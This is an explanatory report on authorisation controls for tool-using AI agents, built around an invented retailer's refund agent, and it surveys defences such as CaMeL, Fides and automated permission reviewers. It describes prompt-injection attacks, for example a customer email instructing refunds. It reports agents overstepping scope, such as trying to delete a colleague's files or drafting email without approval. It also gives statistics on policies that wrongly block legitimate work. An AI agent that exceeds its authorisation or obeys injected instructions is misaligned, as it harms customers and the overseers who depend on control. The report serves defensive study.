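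Some orders need more than one refund. If a customer buys two $40 kettles and they break a week apart, a limit of one refund per order would block the second claim. The service could instead add up all pending and paid refunds on the order, and accept a new one only if it keeps the total within the $80 order value. It has to do this addition in the atomic step too.

### Wrong policies and blocked work

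Code that enforces a policy exactly will also enforce any mistakes in it. Tsai and Bagdasarian give an example of a policy meant to limit email to colleagues at work.com. Its pattern searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the address, so it would also accept a longer domain that starts with work.com. According to the accompanying explanation, the recipient must be one of the user's work contacts, so someone who read only the explanation would probably approve the rule.

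AC4A relies on the application to describe its own calls correctly. An example function in Sharma and Grossman's paper classifies calendar calls as creating, changing or reading something by checking their names for words such as "add" or "edit". It doesn't check for "delete", so a call named `delete_event` would need only permission to read. Testers should therefore compare what each call does with the permission it requires.

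Policies can also be too strict. El Helou and colleagues measured this on synthetic tasks that needed one, two or three tools from real MCP servers:

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Approved tools that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 11% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 19% |

A task usually fails if the model denies even one tool it needs. If the model approved each needed tool independently 57% of the time, it would approve all three tools for a three-tool task only 0.57³ ≈ 19% of the time and deny at least one in the other 81%. El Helou and colleagues report a similar false-negative rate for three-tool tasks, 78%. The model approved 86% of the needed tools on another dataset, whose tasks stated each step more explicitly. Even so, it seems too unreliable to make the final decision on multi-step work. It also approved some wrong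 tools, so a company would need to set a firm limit on what it can approve.

FORGE's AgentDojo result shows that a strict policy can make an agent less able to do legitimate work. FORGE prevented nearly all of the attacks, but the agent completed only 62.5% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 83.7% without it. In the customer-service tests, completion rose on average. Those tests had detailed business rules that already described what the agent should do, whereas the AgentDojo tasks were more varied and often depended on what the agent read. Conseca also has difficulty with such tasks. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, Conseca has to write the policy without seeing the email.

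The refund agent's work is more like the customer-service tests, but its policy will still block some legitimate requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly blocked work, the burden on users and delays, as well as the attacks a system prevents. Before turning the policy on, the retailer can estimate how much legitimate work it would block by testing it on 300 randomly chosen requests that employees have already settled correctly. If the policy would have blocked 24 of them, the best estimate is 8%, or 32 of the 400 daily requests, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 45. Employees would have to settle those requests themselves or approve broader permissions for them.

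## Restricting what happens to data after an agent reads it

In the invented retailer example, the refund agent's policy lets it read the customer's record and order 58213, but has no rule for sending a reply. A rule limiting who can receive replies wouldn't be enough, because a reply to the right customer could still contain information she shouldn't see.

Information-flow control uses labels to separate permission to read data from permission to pass it on. The software labels data when the agent reads it, carries the labels over to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks them before the agent acts on the data or sends it out.

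### How labels combine

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a labelling system for agents, traces confidentiality labels to Bell and LaPadula's security model and integrity labels to Biba's. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) ordered labels by strictness. Data derived from several sources takes the least strict label that is at least as strict as each source's.

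Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this rule to agents. For a label with an integrity level *i* and a set of permitted readers *R*, it is:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". The result is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

Suppose the agent drafts a reply about the broken kettle after reading the customer's email and her card record, which includes the retailer's fraud checks. The email has low integrity because anyone can write to the retailer. The card record has high confidentiality.

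| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Untrusted | Customer, support staff |
| Card record | Trusted | Support staff, payments staff |
| Draft reply | Untrusted | Support staff |

Costa and colleagues describe two basic checks. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The draft fails both checks, so the software blocks it.

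If software uses labels to track restrictions on data, a draft written after the agent reads a customer's card record inherits that record's restrictions, even if the draft only tells the customer that her $40 is on its way. The record was in the model's input, and the software can't determine which parts of the input affected the wording. If an agent reads enough, everything it writes ends up with every restriction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and notes that it defeats the purpose of having labels.

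CaMeL and Fides reduce the problem by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Both build on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one that can call tools but doesn't see untrusted text, and a quarantined one that reads the text but has no tools.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan and a history for every value

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose an employee tells the refund agent, "If the customer on order 58213 reports a broken item, refund it and email her a confirmation."

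1. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, finds out whether the item broke, looks up the price, pays the refund and sends the confirmation.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the quarantined model reads it and returns a value in a set form, here yes or no.
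4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers. A value computed from others keeps their history.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, its arguments and their histories. It returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

If the customer's email contains an instruction to refund her last five orders, the planning model never receives it and the quarantined model can't act on it. The instruction can only change a value, for example to "yes" when nothing broke. If the program had taken the order number from the email, the attacker could have changed that too, so the retailer's policy should require the number to come from the support ticket. Such policies are essential because, as *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out, CaMeL without them still separates the two models but doesn't check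 the flow of data.

Tracking values separately would also help with the retailer's gift requests, which require the agent to open two customers' records. With CaMeL, a confirmation built only from the buyer's order carries only that order's restrictions, so the retailer wouldn't have to block every reply to a gift request.

The main disadvantage is that the model has to plan before it sees any results. A program can include branches, but the model can't rewrite it after an unexpected answer. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, say this reduces the share of tasks that CaMeL completes. The program may also do a lot of work before a policy blocks its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check some rules against the whole program before it starts, and return any violation to the planning model to repair. *Operationalizing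 CaMeL* (2025) adds that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as its error handling, make it harder to give strong guarantees about data flow.

### Fides: labels that follow the agent's loop

Fides, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. The same request would go like this:

1. The planning model starts with the employee's request, so its context (everything it has read so far) is trusted.
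2. The agent fetches the customer's email. The body has a stricter label than the context, so Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. Fides puts the answer in a new variable with the combined label.
4. If the model needs the contents to decide what to do next, it can inspect the variable. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy may block later actions.
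5. Before each tool call, Fides checks the label of the call and of every argument. For an email, the policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body.

An agent can continue its task after inspecting data. The model can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and Fides records this restriction in the answer's label. A policy may then allow a refund based on that answer, although the answer can still be false.

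### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks across four simulated environments. The researchers paired each task with every attack in the same environment and averaged the results over five runs. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against Fides with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against Fides, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. In reviewing such cases, they found that the benchmark sometimes counted an attack as successful when the policy had blocked the call, or when the attack only sent a message that the policy allowed.

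The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the work they would otherwise have blocked. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
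| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% without them. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16 percentage points.

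The test made labelling unusually easy because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company has no list of the attacks it will face. AgentDojo has also become a weak test of security. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left it out of its evaluation because the latest models resist its attacks without any defence.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report a loss of up to 30% in completed AgentDojo tasks across CaMeL and Fides. They object that this comparison in effect allows the unprotected agent unlimited human approvals and the protected agent none. In practice, companies often require an unprotected agent to ask before every consequential action. Under that requirement, an ordinary agent with GPT-4o finished 28.0% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.3%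 for Fides.

They also estimated from their logs that Fides with GPT-4o cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents per task, depending on the environment, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an ordinary agent with the same checks. At 3.3 cents per task, the retailer would pay about $13 a day for 400 requests. The delay may matter more, since Fides took four to eight turns per task, compared with three to four and a half for the ordinary agent.

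### Prudentia: planning around the labels

Fides doesn't show the planning model the policy, so the model may inspect a variable it doesn't need and lose the right to act. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on Fides to avoid this. Prudentia gives the model the labels and the rules for each tool, and instructs it to justify each inspection beforehand.

The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten consequential actions, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action. But if the user misses a malicious item on the list, they have approved that too.

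The table shows the total number of approvals on tasks the agent completed, averaged over five runs of AgentDojo, and the share of tasks it completed with no approval.

| Model | Approvals, Fides | Approvals, Prudentia | Completed alone, Fides | Completed alone, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
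| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

Prudentia did worse than Fides with GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, and much better than Fides with GPT-5. Planning around rules seems to need a capable model, which is encouraging given how much models have improved since GPT-5. No real users took part; the researchers counted the calls that broke the policy and assumed a person would have approved them.

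On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do. Prudentia is also the most expensive of these agents, at 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o.

### Someone has to label the data

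The retailer has to decide who may read each field of a card record and which sources to trust. Some labels can come from the data. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, but acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. If a label is wrong, the software will enforce the wrong restriction.

With APPA, the system Kravchenko and colleagues designed, a company can start before it has labelled everything. Results from unlabelled tools count as "unknown", and the agent can work with them until it attempts something sensitive, such as sending an email. APPA then needs an approved way to determine the label, and blocks the call if there isn't one.

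Before allowing a tool call, the software also has to work out which label the call would produce and check that label. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The agent hasn't read anything confidential before the call, so a check of its current label would let the email go.

An outsider can infer some information from an agent's behaviour even when the data is labelled correctly. Fides tracks data that the agent passes on, but not what its choice of actions reveals. If the agent pays most refunds at once but delays them for customers with a fraud note on file, a customer who is kept waiting can guess that she has one.

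### Release rules decide most of the outcome

Labels only become stricter as data combines, so a useful system needs exceptions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which permits the release of restricted data. Prudentia offers only endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer that the system ask about each call.

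A release rule should specify what it releases, where the data may go and on whose authority, according to *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026). For example, the retailer's head of payments might authorise the agent to include the last four digits of the card in an email to the customer who placed the order. Ordinary code would extract the digits, so the model would never receive the rest of the number or the fraud checks.

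A small change to the rules can determine whether an agent is useful. All 400 of the retailer's daily requests begin with an untrusted message. If the retailer let an agent send email only when its context was trusted, an agent that had read the messages directly couldn't answer any of them. If the retailer also allowed an email whenever the recipient was permitted to read everything in that email, the agent could answer most of them, though an attacker might still influence the wording.

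Kravchenko and colleagues' results show how much a system's performance depends on its policy. On 20 simulated corporate workflows, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks and no attack succeeded. Two versions of Fides completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded. This gap is poor evidence that APPA tracks data better, because the researchers wrote the policies for both systems, and the Fides policies lacked several of the rules the workflows tested, such as who exactly may receive a document. When the researchers removed APPA's suggestions for resolving a blocked call, one model's completion rate fell from 88% to 35%, but still no attack succeeded.

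### Labels disappear at the boundary

Data loses its label when it passes through a system that doesn't preserve labels. Suppose the refund agent copies a fraud note into the retailer's ticket system, which stores plain text. The next day, another agent reads the note in the ticket without its label. CaMeL, Fides and Prudentia don't carry their restrictions from one task to the next, according to Stanley and colleagues.

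The GAAP system keeps a permanent log of what an agent has disclosed to each outside service. In one example, an agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and the user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP treats the confirmation as if it might contain the passport number, so it asks the user before sending the email unless she has already decided whether that friend may have the number.

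GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in the researchers' tests and reduced task completion by up to 10%. Unless someone has described what a service returns, GAAP has to treat every reply as if it could contain everything the agent has ever sent to that service. Stanley and colleagues hope volunteers will write and check these descriptions in a public library. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop a malicious message from triggering a refund that disclosed nothing new.

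### Use in enterprise products

At least one enterprise product included this kind of tracking by late 2026. On 20 May, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that it had added Fides to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation describes labels for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public, private or tied to a user's identity), which pass automatically from one tool call to the next. The framework checks these labels before a sensitive tool runs.

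A company that uses the toolkit still has to write policies for its own tools. It is unclear how many companies run such agents in production. In the May announcement, Microsoft wrote that most agents in production still relied on a defensive prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions.

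## Choosing which actions need approval

Neither the refund agent's policy nor the labels on its data can establish whether a customer's kettle is really broken. The retailer therefore has to decide which of the agent's actions someone should approve first. (The retailer and all its figures are still invented.)

Reversibility, value and novelty are useful criteria for deciding which actions need approval. An action needs less checking beforehand if staff can easily undo it or if it could cost only a few dollars. A familiar action is safer to automate than one the agent has never taken. The criteria can conflict. For example, a $400 refund to the original card involves more money but is familiar, while an email that reveals another customer's address moves no money but is irreversible.

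| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | New agents, and rare actions that nobody can undo | It takes the most time, and attention fades |
| A person approves actions above a threshold | Actions whose value is easy to measure | Smaller errors pass |
| A person approves a plan in advance | Long tasks with predictable steps | The agent may learn something that changes the plan |
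| Saved rules decide | Familiar actions that staff can undo | A broad rule also covers unfamiliar actions |
| A second model decides | Many varied actions that no simple rule describes | The model may not have the company's limits |

### How carefully people review

Fisher and Galluzzo warn in their NIST post that too many approval requests cause consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the agent working. They compare it to MFA bombing, in which an attacker floods someone with login prompts until they approve one, though an agent that asks too often can have the same effect without an attacker.

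Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because if 97% of the proposed commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of them.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

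Testers rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and fatigue reduced that to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic was also using the study to justify replacing prompts with its reviewer. An employee who checks a refund claim against a photo may do much better.

### Reviewing 400 refunds a day

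Suppose 12 of the retailer's 400 daily refunds are wrong and an employee takes one minute to review each refund. Reviewing them all takes 6.7 hours. If she catches 80% of the errors, an average of 2.4 get through each day. If fatigue cuts her catch rate to 30%, 8.4 get through.

A drop to 30% is plausible under one simple model of fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is fully reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. If that limit is 25 reviews, the average catch rate is 29% over 400 reviews and 94% over 40. In Turan's simulation of 125 coding actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer had to check everything, compared with 42% when the system referred only 64% of actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in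 people.

The retailer could instead review only the 40 largest refunds, which contain three of the 12 errors. This takes 40 minutes. At an 80% catch rate, the employee stops 2.4 errors, and the other 9.6 get through.

To compare the money lost, suppose the three large errors average $400 and the nine smaller ones average $30, for a total of $1,470:

| Refunds reviewed | Time | Catch rate | Errors that get through | Money wrongly paid |
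|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | — | 12 | $1,470 |
| All 400 | 6.7 hours | 80% | 2.4 | $294 |
| All 400 | 6.7 hours | 30% | 8.4 | $1,029 |
| 40 largest | 40 minutes | 80% | 9.6 | $510 |

Reviewing only the 40 largest refunds catches fewer errors than having a tired employee review all 400, but it saves much more money because the three large errors account for most of the money at risk. The review takes 40 minutes and saves $960. Reviewing the other 360 refunds would take six more hours and save another $216, and only if the employee still caught 80% of the errors.

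If the retailer's employees review everything, they must catch more than 20% of errors to stop more than they would by reviewing only the 40 largest, and more than 65% to save more money. The retailer therefore needs an estimate of their catch rate before it chooses. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, neither kind of review would stop many errors.

The retailer can't identify the day's 40 largest refunds until the day ends, so it would set a threshold from past orders, say $150. A customer who learned the threshold could split a large claim into several small ones, so the retailer should apply it to each customer's total over several weeks. It also needs separate rules for errors whose harm doesn't depend on the refund amount, such as disclosing confidential information in an email about a $10 refund.

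### Approving a plan

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each one describes the whole task. But a user may also reject a harmless plan because she wants the work done differently, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions by reviewing plans.

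For the kettle complaint, an employee could choose between the plan that uses only the photo and the one that sends the customer's purchase history to a fraud-scoring company. This choice would be harder if the employee approved actions one at a time, because each step of the fraud-scoring plan might look reasonable by itself. Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue.

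A plan can allow for some uncertainty. The employee might approve a refund of up to $40 if the photo shows damage, and require the agent to ask her otherwise. Software then has to enforce those terms. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. The practitioners also cared about being able to undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

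### Saved rules

A saved rule lets someone decide once about a whole class of actions. Rules suit routine work such as running a code formatter, but people often write them too broadly. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many had allowed all Python or Node programs, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing any command.

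In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people control an agent better when they write the rules themselves. The 113 participants, who came from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks.

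Participants in one group approved every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model referred some | Wrote rules |
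|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between them and the group with the model was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

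Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant requested approval. They then approved most of the overreach when asked, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. In the other group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to a person, and people approved 46% of those requests.

Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. The prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight went to 31 rule-writers, and all of them approved the call. The simulation also put no real money or data at risk. Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomisation, but the original random sample gave a similar result. A company that offers "ask" as an option should therefore count it as a future review, with all the weaknesses of other reviews.

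Software could instead learn the rules from past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data they would share with an assistant in various situations. A model then predicted each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of the requests.

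The researchers tested the model only on choices that people had marked "always" or "never", so less settled preferences would probably be harder to predict. Finance would allow the least automation, since participants chose "always share" for 22.2% of financial requests, compared with 55.6% of entertainment requests.

Correctly predicting a user's decision can also mean repeating a bad one. When participants wrongly thought the assistant needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. At the retailer, the data belongs to customers and the company, so an employee's habit of sharing it doesn't authorise the agent to share it.

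### Letting a second model decide

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and a model that approved actions with little explanation. Claude's chatbot sometimes used such a model even under the setting "Needs approval", and created an email draft without asking the user. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users turn automated review on or off, but only for all tools at once. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission they had given.

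Anthropic explains how automated review, which it calls auto mode, works in Claude Code:

1. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and take actions that a narrow saved rule allows.
2. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because developers can review those changes and restore earlier versions.
3. A second model checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful. It doesn't receive tool results either, since they might contain malicious instructions.
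4. If the model blocks an action, the agent can try a safer one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

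OpenAI reports that its reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of the actions referred to it in a sample of internal work from March 2026. This figure measures how rarely the reviewer interrupts people, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

An independent test found much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 development and operations tasks whose requests deliberately left some limits unstated. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old files from an experiment, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's files too.

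The 143 out-of-scope actions looked like ordinary work, unlike the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of human reviewers. Of these actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' results. When the researchers added those rules to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the 132 and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. A stronger model didn't reliably help. These results probably show written limits at their best, because the researchers derived the added rules from the benchmark's answers.

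Even with the limits written down, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. Reversibility is a good reason to skip a human review, but it doesn't make an unauthorised action permissible. An agent shouldn't pay a $5 refund that nobody asked for just because the money is easy to recover.

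The retailer can't assume these miss rates apply to refunds. If they did, two of its 12 daily errors would get through at 17%, and between six and 11 at 54% to 93%. The retailer could try to lower the rate by giving the reviewer the returns policy and the facts from the support ticket.

Adding reviewers can also block legitimate work. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave models 1,215 access requests together with the policies that applied to them. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree prevented the one wrong approval, but the second model vetoed 171 legitimate requests. An ordinary policy engine had supplied the correct answers for all 1,215, so a company with policies this exact doesn't need a model to apply them.

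### Approvals for the refund agent

The retailer could combine the methods as follows:

| Action | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Read the order and photo named in the ticket | The task's policy |
| Refund up to $150 to the original card | The task's policy, then a second model that compares the claim with the photo |
| Refund more than $150 | An employee |
| Email the customer only her own order details | The task's policy, with labels on the data |
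| Email someone new | An employee, for that message and recipient |
| Make an exception to the returns policy | A supervisor, within her own limit |

The employee should see the photo, the price, the customer's recent refunds and the reason the system referred the case to her. Her approval should cover only the order, amount and recipient on the screen, so that the agent has to ask again if it changes any of them.

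## Withdrawing access and testing whether the limits hold

An employee at the fictional retailer approves a $180 refund for a coffee machine. Ten minutes later she learns that a store has already refunded the customer, so she withdraws the approval. Whether the customer gets paid twice depends on how far the agent's request has got.

### What withdrawal can stop

| State of the refund | Effect of withdrawing the approval | What staff still have to do |
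|---|---|---|
| Not started | Stops it, if the refund service checks the current approval | Nothing |
| Waiting in a queue | Stops it only if the service checks again before paying | Remove the queued request |
| Sent to the bank, outcome unknown | Blocks a retry but may not stop the original | Ask the bank whether it paid |
| Completed | None | Ask the customer to return the money |
| Customer data already sent to someone | Prevents further disclosures | Ask the recipient to delete the data |

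A queued request is easy to overlook because it has already passed a check. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose order joins a queue under version 41 of its permissions. Before a worker program submits the order, the system responds to new evidence by cutting the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The worker would still submit the order if it relied on the earlier approval, but would reject it if it compared version numbers.

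The retailer can number its approvals in the same way. The refund service should check the number in the same atomic step that records the refund as pending. Otherwise the employee could withdraw her approval just after the check, and the refund would still go ahead. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this commit-time authorisation in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. The paper examines 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did, and in the other five it stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed.

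Once the refund service has sent the payment to the bank, only the bank can stop it. If the connection then fails, the refund stays pending, as it would after any lost reply. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the refund's authorisation on record until the outcome is clear. Some services can cancel a pending request, while others can only report its status or recognise a duplicate. The retailer should find out which of these its bank offers before it needs them.

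Withdrawing access to a record doesn't erase what the agent has already read. If the agent copied a fraud note into its working notes, it can still use the copy after losing access to the original. Staff have to delete the copy or rely on information-flow labels to stop the agent from sending it elsewhere.

### Removing one delegation and keeping the others

The refund agent sends pictures of damaged goods to a photo agent. Suppose a warranty agent uses the same photo agent, and the retailer decides to end the refund agent's access to it. If the retailer's software cuts off the photo agent and every agent below it, warranty claims stop too.

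Software can also make the opposite mistake and leave an agent with access it should lose. Suppose there is no warranty agent, and the photo agent passes some pictures to another company's agent. Both agents should lose access, but software that tracks only the retailer's own agents would miss the outside one.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule that avoids both mistakes. An agent loses access only if every chain of delegation that authorises it includes the removed link:

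T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

- G is the network of delegations, and e is the link that the retailer removes.
- reach(G) is the set of agents that at least one valid chain connects to a trusted starting point.
- The symbol \ means "without".
- T(e, G) is therefore the set of agents that had access before the removal and have none after it.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another valid link. VERA preserved the shared agent in every case, while the method that cuts off everything below the removed link always stopped it. These were controlled workflows, so the results show that VERA follows its rule, but not how often companies' agents share other agents in this way.

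Withdrawals can also interact. Removing either the refund agent's link or the warranty agent's link leaves the photo agent with access through the other, but removing both disconnects it. Software that works out each removal separately and then combines the answers would wrongly leave the photo agent connected. In randomly generated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

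VERA's rule works only if one valid link is enough. If the retailer required both agents to authorise the photo agent, it would need a different rule. Zhu and Wang (2026) warn in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a shared agent could keep using withdrawn authority because it has another valid source of access. The photo agent should therefore drop the refund agent's unfinished jobs unless the warranty agent has authority for them.

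### How quickly other services find out

VERA determines who should lose access but doesn't deliver the news. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many actions an agent could take in the meantime:

v × (L + d)

After its access is withdrawn, an agent can still take up to v(L + d) actions, where v is the number of actions per second, L is how many seconds a service relies on a permission before checking it again, and d is how many seconds the withdrawal takes to arrive. Suppose a hijacked refund agent still has the support role and pays one refund of up to $500 every second. If the refund service accepts a token for ten minutes and the withdrawal takes five seconds to arrive, the agent could pay 605 refunds, worth up to $302,500. If the service acts on the withdrawal as soon as it arrives, L is zero and the agent could pay only five refunds, worth up to $2,500. A token for a single $40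 refund would limit the loss to $40 in either case.

Token expiry needs no message between services, so it is a useful fallback when a withdrawal message gets lost. Services can withdraw access faster by sending one another security events, and the OpenID Foundation (2025) has approved three final standards for this. One of them, *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, defines a "session revoked" event and applies to "human or robotic users". If the retailer disabled the refund agent, its identity provider could send this event to the company that stores the support tickets, and that company could end the agent's session at once.

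Both companies would have to support the standard. A companion profile for making different products work together was still under revision in September 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The retailer should therefore test the connection with each supplier.

### Stopping an agent mid-task

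In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. His reason, Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, is that companies can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, yet they give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella therefore wants companies to treat models as insider risks and to keep the controls outside the model. He assumes only that any capable insider can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, not that models are malicious.

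Microsoft sells both agents and tools to control them, but the argument doesn't depend on whose tools a company buys. Making sure an agent stops when told to is harder. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that their pause, cancel and timeout controls did not always prevent an action from taking effect.

Zhu and Wang explain why the usual signs of success can mislead:

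| Sign that the agent has stopped | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | Work already under way may finish |
| The agent's program exits | Queued jobs and other agents may continue |
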